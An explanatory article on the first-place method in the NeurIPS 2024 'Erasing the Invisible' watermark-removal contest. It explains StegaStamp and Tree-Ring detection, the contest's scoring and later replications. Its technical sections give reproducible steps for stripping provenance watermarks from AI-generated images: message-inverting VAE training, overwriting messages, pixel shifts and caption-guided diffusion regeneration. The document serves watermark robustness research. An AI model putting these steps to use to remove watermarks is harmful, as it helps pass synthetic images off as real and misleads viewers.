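# The winning watermark-removal method in the NeurIPS 2024 "Erasing the Invisible" challenge

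## Invisible watermarks and how the contest scored their removal

In December 2024, a team from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi won both tracks of "Erasing the Invisible", a contest to remove hidden watermarks from AI-generated images without visibly harming them. The contest was part of NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. Entrants knew which watermarking methods they faced in one track and knew nothing about the methods in the other. About 96% of the team's images got past the detector in each track. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's method.

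An invisible watermark is a signal in an image that viewers cannot see but a detector can find. Companies that run image generators use these watermarks to mark pictures as machine-made. Google's SynthID has marked hundreds of millions of images, according to MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn’t there* (2026). The European Union's guidelines for Article 50 of its AI Act rely on watermarking to tell synthetic images from real ones.

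### How the signal gets in and how a detector finds it

A watermarking scheme has four parts: an embedder, a key that the operator keeps secret, a detector and a threshold. The embedder adds a signal to the image, and the key determines what that signal looks like. The detector recovers what it can of the signal from a suspect image and measures its distance from the key. If the distance is below the threshold, the detector flags the image as watermarked. An attacker therefore only has to push the distance past the threshold, which doesn't require erasing every trace of the signal.

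*WAVES* (An, Ding et al., 2024), the benchmark on which the organisers modelled the contest, divides watermarking schemes into two families. Post-processing schemes add the watermark to a finished image. They work with any generator but can leave visible flaws. In-processing schemes embed the watermark during generation, which largely avoids these flaws.

StegaStamp (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) is a post-processing scheme designed to hide web links in photographs, including printed ones. One neural network, the encoder, takes an image and a string of bits and returns a nearly identical image that carries the bits. A second network, the decoder, reads them back. The inventors trained both networks so that the bits would survive printing and re-photographing, and the scheme is also robust to cropping, compression and changes of brightness. The version discussed here carries 100 bits. To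 use it as a watermark, an operator embeds a known message, and the detector decodes 100 bits from the suspect image and counts how many differ from that message.

The other scheme depends on two kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses one network to compress an image into a small code and another to rebuild the image from that code. The rebuilt image differs slightly from the original because the code can't hold every detail. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step until a picture remains. It relies on its training to estimate how much of a noisy picture is noise. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, runs the diffusion steps on a VAE's small code, then uses the VAE to turn the result into a full-size image.

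In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) change the noise from which the diffusion model starts, not the finished image. They take the Fourier transform of that noise, which rewrites the array as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. Within a circle that covers the lowest frequencies, they replace the random values with a key. The model then generates an image as usual. The key causes only small differences in the scene's layout, which a viewer cannot tell from the ordinary variation between generated images.

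To find the key, the detector has to recover the starting noise, so it runs the generator in reverse. It first passes the image through the VAE's encoder to obtain the code. In normal generation, each step estimates the noise in the current array, uses the estimate to guess the clean picture, and mixes that guess with slightly less noise than before. The detector makes the same estimate and guess but mixes in slightly more noise, repeating this until it reaches an approximation of the starting noise. This procedure is called DDIM inversion, after the sampling method it reverses. It works because the sampling method adds no fresh randomness and neighbouring steps change the array by nearly the same amount. Wen and colleagues found that it recovers the noise well enough even without the text prompt used to generate the image.

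The detector then takes the Fourier transform of the recovered noise and computes an average distance from the key:

d = (1/|M|) × Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|

Here M is the set of positions inside the circle, |M| is the number of those positions, kᵢ is the key's value at position i, and yᵢ is the recovered value there. A small d means the key is present.

Wen and colleagues tried three kinds of key. A key of all zeros survives a sideways shift of the picture, because a shift multiplies each Fourier value by a complex number, which leaves zeros unchanged. But every operator would then have the same key. Random values allow many different keys but lose that protection. Rings of constant value, which gave the scheme its name, survive rotation because turning a ring about its centre doesn't change it.

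### Setting the threshold

A detector will sometimes flag an unwatermarked image at any threshold. The contest fixed the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked images wrongly flagged, at 0.1%.

StegaStamp embeds a 100-bit message. If an unwatermarked image decodes to 100 random bits, each bit has an even chance of disagreeing with the operator's message, so the number of wrong bits averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of 34 or fewer wrong bits is about 0.09%, and the chance of 35 or fewer is about 0.18%. A detector limited to a 0.1% false positive rate can therefore accept at most 34 wrong bits, and an attacker who makes 35 bits wrong evades this detector.

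The organisers took the 0.1% false-positive rate from *WAVES*, which argues for a strict rate because a false alarm labels a real photograph as artificial. Wen and colleagues had tested Tree-Ring at 1%. In the StegaStamp example, a 1% rate would let the detector accept 37 wrong bits, so the stricter rate makes the watermark slightly easier to remove.

Real decoders may not behave like coin tosses on unwatermarked images, and Tree-Ring's distance is not a count of bits, so the organisers set each threshold by experiment. They measured the distance between known messages and the detector's output on 10,000 unwatermarked images, and chose the threshold from the low end of those distances. At a rate of 0.1%, ten of the 10,000 images should fall below it. Shamshad and colleagues write that the organisers used the "0.001st percentile", which would correspond to a tenth of one image. This appears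 to be a slip, because 0.1% is 0.001 as a fraction but the 0.1st as a percentile.

### The rules of the contest

Researchers at the University of Maryland led the contest, with co-organisers at Yale, Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and San Diego. Two of the organisers, Yuxin Wen and Tom Goldstein, had helped invent Tree-Ring. The watermarking start-up Trufo and a Maryland computing institute funded $7,000 in prizes, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks*. First prize was $3,200 in the track that gave entrants no information and $1,200 in the other.

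Entrants could submit from 16 September to 7 November 2024, two days longer than planned because of trouble with the hosting platform. They downloaded a folder of watermarked images, attacked them and uploaded the results. Each track had 300 images:

- In the beige-box track, a label told entrants which watermarking method each image carried, but not its key or settings. Half of the images carried a modified StegaStamp and half a variant of Tree-Ring.
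- In the black-box track, entrants received the images and nothing else. The organisers meant this track to resemble commercial practice, where Erasing the Invisible, the contest's own site, notes that companies keep their methods confidential.

Across the contest the organisers used eight watermarking pipelines, from old and simple methods to recent ones.

Teams could submit images to the leaderboard up to five times a day and see their score, which allowed at most 265 scored attempts per track over the 53-day contest. In *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, the organisers (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) report 2,722 submissions from 298 teams.

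The prizes depended on more than the automatic score. The rules on Erasing the Invisible (2024) required the leading teams to submit their methods and code for checking and banned exploiting loopholes, such as a leak of the underlying model. Human judges then selected the winners, so that no team could win with images that scored well on the quality measures but looked bad.

### Two scores combined into one

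The contest gave each entry a detection score and a quality score, and for both a lower number is better for the attacker. The detection score is the share of attacked images that the detector still flags as watermarked. With 300 images in a track, one image is worth 1/300, or 0.0033. The quality score is a weighted sum of eight measures of how far the attack changed the images. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

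total = √(detection² + quality²)

MBZUAI's black-box entry had a detection score of 0.043 and a quality score of 0.136. The square root of the sum of the two scores' squares is 0.143.

The formula penalises both doing nothing and destroying the images. An entrant who returned the images untouched would have a detection score near 1, and one who returned grey rectangles would defeat the detector but score badly on quality. Among good entries, quality counts for much more than detection. In the worked example, the square of the quality score is about ten times the square of the detection score. If the team had removed every watermark at the same quality, its total would have improved only from 0.143 to 0.136.

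The eight measures have very different units, so they need a common scale. *WAVES* derives one from a large collection of images produced by 26 attacks on three watermarking schemes. For each measure, it assigns 0.1 to the value that separates the least damaged tenth of those images from the rest, and 0.9 to the value that separates the most damaged tenth from the rest. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues, 2025), by the team that came fifth, gives the weights that the contest then applied to the raw measurements:

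| Measure | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixel values, before and after the attack | −0.00222 |
| SSIM | Local patterns of brightness and contrast | −0.113 |
| NMI | How well one image's pixel values predict the other's | −0.0988 |
| LPIPS | Features from a neural network, chosen to match human perception | 0.341 |
| FID | Statistics of the whole set of images | 0.00153 |
| CLIP-FID | The same, with features from the image-and-text model CLIP | 0.00507 |
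| Change in aesthetics | A model's rating of how attractive the image is | 0.0450 |
| Change in artifacts | A model's rating of visible flaws | −0.144 |

The first three measures rise as the two images become more alike, which is why their weights are negative.

These weights appear to be incomplete. A straight line that runs through 0.1 at one value and 0.9 at another generally has a constant term, and a sum of eight such lines would have one too, but the printed formula has none. Shamshad and colleagues report six of the eight measures for their StegaStamp images. With the printed weights, these add up to about −0.10, whereas every quality score at the top of the leaderboards is positive. The two unreported measures would have to contribute about 0.25 to reach the team's published score for the track. A missing constant term is the more likely explanation, and without it nobody can recompute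 the quality scores from the printed weights.

### The leaderboards

Shamshad and colleagues give the top three entries in each track. The last column multiplies the detection score by 300.

| Track | Rank | Team | Detection | Quality | Total | Images still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beige-box | 1 | MBZUAI | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 | 11 |
| Beige-box | 2 | Sony | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 15 |
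| Beige-box | 3 | Sharif | 0.127 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 38 |
| Black-box | 1 | MBZUAI | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.143 | 13 |
| Black-box | 2 | Sharif | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.170 | 19 |
| Black-box | 3 | UFL | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.197 | 26 |

MBZUAI led on both detection and quality in both tracks. The paper reports MBZUAI's detection lead over the runner-up as 26% in the beige-box track and 31.7% in the black-box track, which amounts to four and six images respectively. Most of the gap in total score came from quality.

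The sources disagree about third place in the black-box track. The University of Maryland lists the team from Sony, while the paper's table lists UFL. The university does not say who came second in that track. Both sources put MBZUAI first in each track, and their beige-box rankings match. *Winning Solution to the NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, a later poster by the winners, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, repeats the paper's scores but lists the other entrants under different names, apparently their accounts on the platform, so it does not resolve the disagreement. Possibly the paper reproduces the automatic leaderboard and the university reports the order after the judges' checks.

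Ding and colleagues found that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average while keeping visual quality high. The figures for the winning team, MBZUAI, were 96.3% in the beige-box track and 95.7% in the black-box track.

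## Removing a watermark when the method is known

An attacker designs an adaptive attack around the particular watermarking method in use. The attacker doesn't have the key but studies how the method embeds its signal, then changes the image in the way that disturbs that signal most. Blurring and compression, by contrast, are not tailored to the watermark. In MBZUAI's *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models*, Nils Lukas, a member of the winning team, complains that most evaluations assume an attacker who has never seen the algorithm, which he compares to testing a lock only on people who don't know how locks work. Lukas was discussing text watermarks, but the same reasoning underlies the beige-box track, which used images.

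MBZUAI's team built one attack for the StegaStamp half of the track and another for the Tree-Ring half. The other leading teams also matched their attacks to the watermark, according to the University of Maryland.

### Turning a StegaStamp message into its inverse

The *WAVES* benchmark comes with a trained StegaStamp encoder, so anyone can watermark their own pictures with any message. Shamshad and colleagues used it to make training data. They generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion and made two watermarked copies of each, one with a random 100-bit message and the other with its bitwise inverse, in which every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. The two copies differ only in the watermark.

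The team then took the VAE of SDXL, another public image generator, and trained it further to turn the first version into the second. The training minimised this loss:

L(θ, φ) = ‖D(E(x_w)) − x_i‖²

Here x_w is the image with the original message and x_i is the same image with the inverse message. E is the VAE's encoder, with parameters θ, and D is its decoder, with parameters φ. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between output and target at every pixel. Using x_i as the target instead of x_w trains the VAE to attack the watermark by inverting its message, rather than to reproduce its input. Training took less than two hours on one graphics card.

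Because the messages were random, the VAE couldn't have reduced the loss with a single fixed correction. It had to learn how StegaStamp writes bits in general and how to reverse them, so it can work on an image whose message the attacker doesn't know.

The team also had the clean images and could have used those as targets. The paper doesn't explain why the team chose the inverse or compare the two, but a simple argument supports the choice. Suppose the signal for one bit is +1 in the watermarked image, 0 in the clean image and −1 in the inverse. A network that gets 60% of the way to the clean target leaves a signal of +0.4, which StegaStamp's robust decoder may still read correctly. A network that gets 60% of the way to the inverse target leaves a signal of −0.2, so the bit decodes wrongly. Getting halfway to the inverse is enough to erase the bit. This assumes that the encoder's changes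 for a 0 and a 1 are roughly mirror images, which is a simplification.

The attack works because only the message in a StegaStamp watermark is secret. The embedding method is public, so an attacker can produce as many training examples as they need. The organisers had modified the version of StegaStamp used in the contest, but an attack trained on the public version still worked. The contest doesn't show whether an operator would be safer training a new encoder from scratch and keeping it private.

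### Repairing the image

The VAE's output had weaker colour and contrast than the original, so the team added two repair steps.

The first is a separate optimisation for each image. The team adjusted the parameters of a second VAE to bring its output closer to the original, using a loss that combined squared pixel error with LPIPS and SSIM, two of the contest's quality measures. Entrants had only the watermarked image to use as the original, so this step pulls the output back towards it. That helps the attacker only if the visible features return before the watermark does.

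The second step works in CIELAB, a colour space that describes each pixel by one lightness value and two colour values. The team copied both colour values from the watermarked image. It kept the lightness from the previous step but rescaled it:

L_final = (σ_w / σ_c) × (L_c − μ_c) + μ_w

L_c is a pixel's lightness before rescaling, μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of lightness across that image, and μ_w and σ_w are the same quantities for the watermarked image. The formula restores the watermarked image's overall brightness and contrast without copying its fine pattern of light and dark. The colour values are copied directly, so any part of the watermark in them comes back.

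Shamshad and colleagues scored the attack after each stage. The figures appear to cover all 300 images, because the last row equals the team's score for the whole track. The third column converts the detection score on that assumption.

| Stage | Detection | Images still flagged | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE alone | 0.023 | 7 | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| With per-image optimisation | 0.033 | 10 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
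| With colour and contrast transfer | 0.037 | 11 | 0.153 | 0.157 |

According to the paper's figures, the detector flagged four more images after the repair than before, although the paper describes the repair as restoring the image without reintroducing the watermark. Under the contest's formula, the gain in quality far outweighed these four detections. The colour and contrast transfer added only one detection even though it copied the original colours, which suggests that the decoder relies mainly on lightness.

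Two of the standard measures show how much the repair improved the StegaStamp images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images' pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. The repair raised PSNR from 21.9 to 28.1 decibels, which corresponds to a drop in typical pixel error from about 20 levels to about 10. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images, rose from 0.647 to 0.823.

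### How far the message moves

The contest scores show only whether an image passed the detector. *Erasing the Invisible*, a student project by Sawant, Bartakke and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, measured errors in the watermark's message. The students rebuilt the winning method because its code wasn't public. They had no access to the contest's server, so they ran the StegaStamp decoder on their own images and counted the wrong bits.

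| Images | Mean wrong bits out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Training images, before the attack | 0.08 |
| Training images, after the VAE | 76.6 |
| Test images, after the VAE | 63.8 |
| Test images, after the VAE and repair | 46.8 |

All three averages after the attack are well above the coin-toss limit of 34 wrong bits, so the project's results support the claim that the method defeats StegaStamp.

An erased message would give about 50 wrong bits. The VAE averages 63.8, so it writes part of the inverse message as well as erasing the original. It does this less well on test images than on its training images. The repair then lowers the average by 17 bits to 46.8, slightly below 50. Sawant and colleagues attribute this to the restored colour and contrast, which recover part of the hidden signal. That agrees with the winners' table. Despite the large shift, few images cross the threshold because the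 average image is still about 12 wrong bits above it. If each bit independently had a 46.8% chance of being wrong, about 0.7% of images would have 34 wrong bits or fewer. Real images probably vary more than this.

The students' repaired images were somewhat worse than the winners', with a PSNR of 26.4 decibels and an SSIM of 0.777. The students write in their abstract that their implementation "matches or slightly improves on" the original, but that isn't true of these StegaStamp figures.

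The contest's detector flagged an image only if the decoded message was close to the known one. An operator might try to take advantage of the inversion with a two-sided detector, which would also flag messages close to the inverse. Checking for both doubles the chance of a false positive, so the operator would have to tighten the limits to 33 or fewer wrong bits for the known message and 67 or more for its inverse. With random bits, this gives a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

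The training images average 76.6 wrong bits, so such a detector would probably catch most of them. The test images average 63.8, just short of the limit. If the bits are again independent, the detector would catch roughly 29% of the test images before repair and fewer than 1% after. The repair slightly weakens the attack against the contest's detector, but it would hide the inversion from a two-sided detector.

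### Writing a new message over the old one

Serzhenko and colleagues, who came fifth, attacked StegaStamp without training anything. They read the hidden message with the StegaStamp decoder, inverted every bit, and used the encoder to write the inverted message into the same image. They report that the detector flagged none of the 150 images and that the quality score was 0.130.

Those figures must cover only the StegaStamp half of the track. A total of 0.130 on all 300 images would have beaten MBZUAI's 0.157, but the team finished fifth. Presumably it did worse on Tree-Ring.

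Serzhenko and colleagues don't state which trained version of StegaStamp they used. The organisers had warned entrants on Erasing the Invisible's *Getting started* page that the contest would use different models and watermarks from those in the practice kit. The team therefore probably used a public version, as MBZUAI did, and it was similar enough to the organisers' modified version to replace the messages in the contest images.

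This result suggests that a simpler attack than the VAE would have been enough against StegaStamp. The encoder works equally well for an attacker, whose message replaces the operator's. The two-sided detector would catch almost all of these images, since nearly every bit would be wrong. But an attacker who knew about that check could avoid it by writing a random message, which would still be readable as a StegaStamp message but would differ from the operator's in about 50 bits.

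### Shifting a Tree-Ring image sideways

The attack on Tree-Ring is even simpler and needs no generative model or training. The team moved each image 7 pixels sideways. This left a visible seam at the edge, so they restored the leftmost 7 columns of the original.

It works because the Fourier transform records each wave's position as an angle, called its phase. Moving the array sideways leaves every strength unchanged but turns the phases. This is the Fourier shift theorem. For a wave that repeats u times across an array of width W, a shift of Δ turns the phase by

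360° × u × Δ / W

The size of the effect follows from the theorem, though Shamshad and colleagues don't calculate it. Stable Diffusion's VAE compresses an image 512 pixels wide into a grid 64 cells wide, so each cell covers 8 pixels and a 7-pixel shift is 0.875 of a cell. At frequency 10, that shift turns the phase by 360° × 10 × 0.875 / 64, or about 49°. A 14-pixel shift turns it by about 98°.

Tree-Ring's detector compares values with the key by phase as well as strength. If a value keeps its strength but its phase turns by an angle Φ, its distance from the key is 2 sin(Φ/2) times that strength. *MarkCleaner* (Kong, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in its analysis of the scheme. At this frequency, a 7-pixel shift turns the phase by 49 degrees, which gives a distance of 0.83 times the strength, and a 14-pixel shift turns it by 98 degrees, which gives 1.51. A completely random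 phase would give 1.27 on average, so the 7-pixel shift damages the match but leaves it better than chance, while the 14-pixel shift destroys it.

The shift changes most of the key less than these figures suggest, because slower waves turn by smaller angles and a sideways shift has no effect on waves that vary only from top to bottom. The calculation also assumes that the VAE and the detector's inversion preserve the shift without adding errors. Kong and colleagues point out that the VAE does add errors when the shift isn't a whole number of cells, which would help the attacker.

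Wen and colleagues, who invented the watermark, list crops, flips and rotations among the changes that their patterns withstand, but not shifts. Of the three keys they tried, only the all-zeros one resists a shift.

A larger shift would damage the watermark more, but the contest's rules would also penalise it more. PSNR and SSIM compare pixels at fixed positions, so any displacement lowers them, even one that a viewer wouldn't notice. Shamshad and colleagues report markedly lower PSNR and SSIM for the shifted images than for the repaired StegaStamp ones. They chose a 7-pixel shift by experiment as a compromise between watermark removal and image quality.

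### Why later tests found a weaker effect

The 7-pixel shift was effective in the contest. The detector flagged only 11 images in the beige-box track. Even if all 11 carried Tree-Ring, they would be about 7% of the 150 Tree-Ring images.

Later measurements found the attack less effective. Sawant and colleagues tried shifts of 2 to 15 pixels and also restored the edge columns. Detection fell as the shift grew, but they needed a shift of 14 pixels to bring it down to about 16%. They report a false positive rate of 0.1% in their results, although one description of the test gives 1%.

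Kong and colleagues applied a 7-pixel shift and a 5-degree rotation together to 1,000 images. Detection fell only from 100% to 60%, at a false positive rate of 1%. This is well short of their theoretical prediction that a rotation of at least 3.6 degrees should make detection fail reliably.

Kong and colleagues have stronger evidence that displacement can defeat Tree-Ring. In their main comparison, a translation attack left no Tree-Ring image detectable, even though it was adjusted to damage images about as much as the other methods did. They also built a removal network, MarkCleaner, and trained it to output a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy of its input. Like MBZUAI's VAE, it was trained on targets that differ from the input in the way that harms the watermark. MarkCleaner cut Tree-Ring detection to 0.1%. When the researchers removed the displacement from the training targets,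 the network still produced faithful images, but the detector found the watermark in all of them. A displacement of only 7 pixels may still not be enough to defeat Tree-Ring.

*Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), a study of how to fake the watermark, offers one reason why detection can survive a small shift. It cites earlier work that traced part of the scheme's robustness to an accidental side effect. Embedding the key changes the overall distribution of the noise values, which helps detection even when the pattern matches poorly. A shift changes phases but not strengths, so it may leave some of this effect intact.

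Several differences could explain the contest result:

- The organisers used a variant of Tree-Ring. Its key, the size of its circle or its detector may have made it more sensitive to shifts than the standard version.
- The contest's false positive rate was a tenth of the one Kong and colleagues used, which made evasion easier.
- The team could use its leaderboard scores to adjust the shift to the images and detector that would decide the result.

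The variant is probably the most important of these. Tuning one number on 150 images can find the shift that works best against a particular detector, but is unlikely to make a generally weak attack look almost perfect. If the students did use 0.1%, the stricter threshold doesn't explain their result either.

Ding and colleagues have released the contest's dataset and evaluation toolkit, so other researchers can test this question directly by applying shifts of different sizes to the same images and comparing the results with those for standard Tree-Ring.

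## Removing a watermark when the method is unknown

Entrants in the black-box track had no labels identifying the watermarking method, so they couldn't start from a known scheme. The usual tool is a regeneration attack, in which the attacker partly destroys the image with noise or compression, then rebuilds it with a generative model. The model learned from ordinary pictures, so it tends to restore the scene but not the watermark.

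The winners' attack on StegaStamp also passed images through a generative network, but it was adaptive because the team had first trained that network on StegaStamp messages. A regeneration attack needs no training on the watermark, so an attacker can use the same model against any scheme.

### Why noise can erase a small change

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, write the attack as one formula:

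x̂ = A(φ(x_w) + noise)

Here φ turns the watermarked image x_w into another representation, such as a VAE's code. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to this representation. A denoiser or diffusion model, A, then turns the noisy representation into a new image, x̂.

Zhao and colleagues prove that enough noise defeats every possible detector. Suppose the watermark changes the image by at most Δ, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The representation multiplies that distance by at most L, so the clean and watermarked versions end up at most LΔ apart. Adding noise turns each version into a cloud of possible points about σ wide. If σ is as large as LΔ, the clouds overlap heavily, and a single noisy point reveals little about which version it came from. The model rebuilds the image from that point alone, so it can't recover the lost information.

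For a detector with false positive rate ε, the share of watermarked images that it can still flag is at most

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − LΔ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At the contest's false positive rate of 0.1%, the formula gives these limits:

| LΔ/σ | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 82% |

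The guarantee therefore depends on how much noise the attacker can add without ruining the image. With unlimited noise, the output no longer depends on the input, and the picture disappears along with the watermark. A second theorem, on image quality, shows that if a model can rebuild a clean image after a given amount of noise, it can rebuild the watermarked version almost as reliably. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model can rebuild the clean image at that noise level.

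The factor L is another weak point. Neural networks can react strongly to tiny, chosen changes, so a designer might build a watermark that the attacker's network amplifies. Zhao and colleagues concede that such a watermark would better resist attacks through that network, though not noise added directly to the pixels. In the existing schemes they measured, the networks shrank the watermark instead. Strictly, the proof also doesn't cover a plain VAE, because the noise a VAE adds varies with the image.

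The researchers tested the attack on four post-processing schemes, using 500 photographs and 500 generated images. Their VAE and diffusion attacks removed more than 99% of the watermarks from three schemes. Removing StegaStamp's watermarks required a diffusion model with substantial noise. This fits the theory, because StegaStamp changes images more. Its watermarked photographs had a PSNR of 28.5 decibels against the originals, compared with 40.6 for RivaGAN, one of the other three schemes, so its typical pixel change was about four times as large. If the representation shrinks both watermarks equally, an attacker needs about four times as much noise against StegaStamp to get the same guarantee.

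### Watermarks tied to the picture's content

The argument does not apply to Tree-Ring because Δ is large. Tree-Ring's key changes the layout of the scene, so the watermarked image differs at many pixels from the one the same prompt would have produced without the key. Regeneration is meant to preserve that layout, which helps carry the watermark.

Zhao and colleagues found that the detector still flagged at least 99.4% of Tree-Ring images after each attack, at a false positive rate of 1%. They reported only one moderate diffusion setting for Tree-Ring, though they tried settings more than three times as long on the other schemes. The result shows that ordinary regeneration fails against Tree-Ring, but it does not show how much noise would remove the watermark.

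An attacker in the black-box track couldn't know which kind of watermark an image carried. Light regeneration might leave a StegaStamp message readable, and heavier regeneration might damage the image without removing a Tree-Ring pattern.

### Four groups of images

Shamshad and colleagues looked for clues in each image and in its Fourier magnitude spectrum, a plot of the strength of each wave that makes up the image. They then sorted all 300 images by eye into four groups and chose a treatment for each group. The counts below come from the paper's list of image numbers.

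| Visible pattern | Images | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | Diffusion at high strength (0.16) |
| Border artefacts in the picture | 49 | The VAE method used on StegaStamp |
| Circles in the Fourier spectrum | 49 | The VAE method used on StegaStamp |
| Squares in the Fourier spectrum | 100 | Diffusion at low strength (0.04), then a 7-pixel shift |

The paper's written algorithm is inconsistent with its text about this assignment. It numbers the groups in a different order, so a literal reading would apply the strong diffusion to the images with border artefacts. The table above follows the text. The winners' poster, also by Shamshad and colleagues, gives the same order as the text. The quality results also support this order, because the images with square patterns have low PSNR and SSIM scores, as expected after a sideways shift.

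The team relied on heavy noise for the images without a visible pattern, since it had nothing specific to attack. It reused its StegaStamp method for the border and circular patterns. That method needs a watermark encoder to make the training pairs, and the paper mentions only StegaStamp's. The team probably hoped that these watermarks were similar enough to StegaStamp for the same attack to work.

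Tree-Ring puts its rings in the Fourier transform of the starting noise, not of the finished picture, so the circles don't necessarily indicate Tree-Ring. The team instead used its Tree-Ring attack on the square patterns. Combining mild diffusion with a shift makes sense if those images carried something that regeneration alone couldn't remove, but the paper doesn't report separate results for each step.

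Neither the winners' paper nor the University of Maryland's account identifies the watermark behind each group, and the abstract of the report by Ding and colleagues names no watermarks. The university mentions "complex compositions" in this track, which may mean that some images carried more than one watermark. The group sizes, which are close to 100, 50, 50 and 100, are another hint. The contest had eight watermarking pipelines, two of which appeared in the beige-box track. If the other six supplied 50 images each, the two larger groups would each contain images from two pipelines that looked alike to the team.

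The leaderboard could have helped the team match treatments to groups. A group of 49 images accounts for 0.163 of the detection score, so changing the treatment of that group alone would have shown clearly whether the new treatment worked. The paper doesn't say the team did this, but it cites leaderboard results as the reason for preferring one diffusion model over others.

Shamshad and colleagues say that tailored treatments work better than a single setting for all images, but they publish no scores for a single setting. Sawant and colleagues, the students who rebuilt the method, draw the same conclusion, also without reporting that comparison. In their black-box results, they compare their image quality with the winners' for each group of images.

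### How much noise to add

The diffusion treatment has one main control, the strength s, which runs from 0 to 1. In the paper's formula, the noisy starting point is

x = √(1 − s) × x_w + √s × ε

where x_w is the watermarked image and ε is random noise. At a strength of 0.04, the noise has a weight of 0.2 and the image 0.98. At 0.16, the noise has a weight of 0.4 and the image 0.92. Low strength preserves fine detail but may leave the watermark readable, while high strength removes more of the watermark and forces the model to invent more of the picture.

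The team tried four versions of Stable Diffusion at strengths from 0.04 to 0.25 and found that PSNR fell sharply near 0.10, from 26 to 22 decibels. That corresponds to a rise in typical pixel error from about 13 levels to about 20. The two strengths the team chose lie on either side of this drop. Running 100 denoising steps instead of 25 improved PSNR by only about half a decibel, so extra computation couldn't make up for the damage from too much noise.

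The team used written captions to limit the damage. They had ChatGPT describe each image, for example as "a medieval castle on a hilltop surrounded by forests", and gave the description to the diffusion model. When noise has blurred a detail, the caption makes the model more likely to replace it with something fitting. The team kept the caption's influence at its ordinary level because amplifying it made the pictures look stylised. The paper reports no test without captions, so it is unclear how much they helped.

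Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) object in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* that regeneration with a prompt assumes access to the image's original prompt, which an outsider rarely has. Using a caption written from the finished image largely avoids this problem.

The images without visible artefacts needed the strongest treatment and lost the most perceptual quality, including some fine detail. The shifted images scored worse on PSNR and SSIM because of the displacement. The paper doesn't break down detection by group, but even if all 13 images that the detector flagged in this track came from the group without artefacts, the strong treatment worked on at least 87% of that group.

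### Attempts that failed

Shamshad and colleagues also describe several methods they abandoned. One used ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a guide such as a line drawing. The team extracted the edges of each image, wrote a caption that included its colours, and generated a new version from both. The results looked coherent but largely kept their watermarks. The team attributes this to tight guidance, which they say preserves parts of the watermark signal along with the picture. The model may also have received the watermarked picture itself, as one figure caption suggests by describing the process as image-to-image, and this could have helped the watermarks survive.

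Four rounds of regeneration, each adding noise to the image and then rebuilding it, removed most traces of the watermark but washed out textures and fine detail. In each round, the model can replace more of the real detail with generated detail.

Adding a disruptive pattern directly to the images reduced their quality without removing the watermarks. The team also tried small changes designed to alter the outputs of several image encoders at once, but these had no meaningful effect on the watermarks. A change that alters one network's output does not necessarily disturb the signal that a different, unknown detector uses.

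In its last main attempt, the team trained a randomly initialised network to reproduce a single watermarked image. Such networks tend to learn broad, natural-looking structure before fine irregularities, so stopping training early can leave the watermark out. This removed most watermarks but smoothed textures and shifted colours, and it was slow.

Liang, Li and Sun (2025) report much better results with the same idea in *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior*. They say an intermediate stage reliably yields an image that evades detection and still looks good. The difference may come from choosing when to stop. An attacker needs some way to tell when the watermark is gone, and five scored submissions a day would help little with 300 separate images.

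### How much secrecy protects a watermark

In the black-box track, which hid the watermarking method, the detector flagged only two more of the winners' images than in the beige-box track, and their quality score was better. Bulychev and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that attackers remove watermarks more effectively when they know the method, but the winners' scores barely support this. The two tracks also used different mixes of watermarks, so the scores can't isolate the effect of secrecy.

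Bulychev and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a hidden method can be recognised. They trained an image classifier on 500 images from each of eight watermarking methods and 500 unwatermarked images, without access to keys or detectors. It correctly classified 95.3% of new images from the same collection and 87.8% of images from a different collection, compared with about 11% for guessing. They then used its results to choose a second watermark to write over the first.

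The classifier identified every StegaStamp image in both tests. Tree-Ring was harder, at 78% and 73%, and the classifier often confused it with ZoDiac, another scheme that hides a ring-shaped frequency pattern. Several other schemes scored above 96% in both tests even though their changes are meant to be imperceptible. The images that the winning team grouped as having no visible artefacts may therefore have contained patterns that a trained network could find.

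The classifier was less accurate on unwatermarked images. It wrongly reported a watermark in about a third of those from the second collection and in 93% of those from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Overall accuracy fell to 76.2% in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test, which left out Tree-Ring and one other scheme built for a specific generator. The classifier still named the right method for about 88% of the watermarked images in that test, so it is much better at telling which watermark an image carries than whether it carries one. This matters little to an attacker, since treating a clean image by mistake only reduces its quality somewhat.

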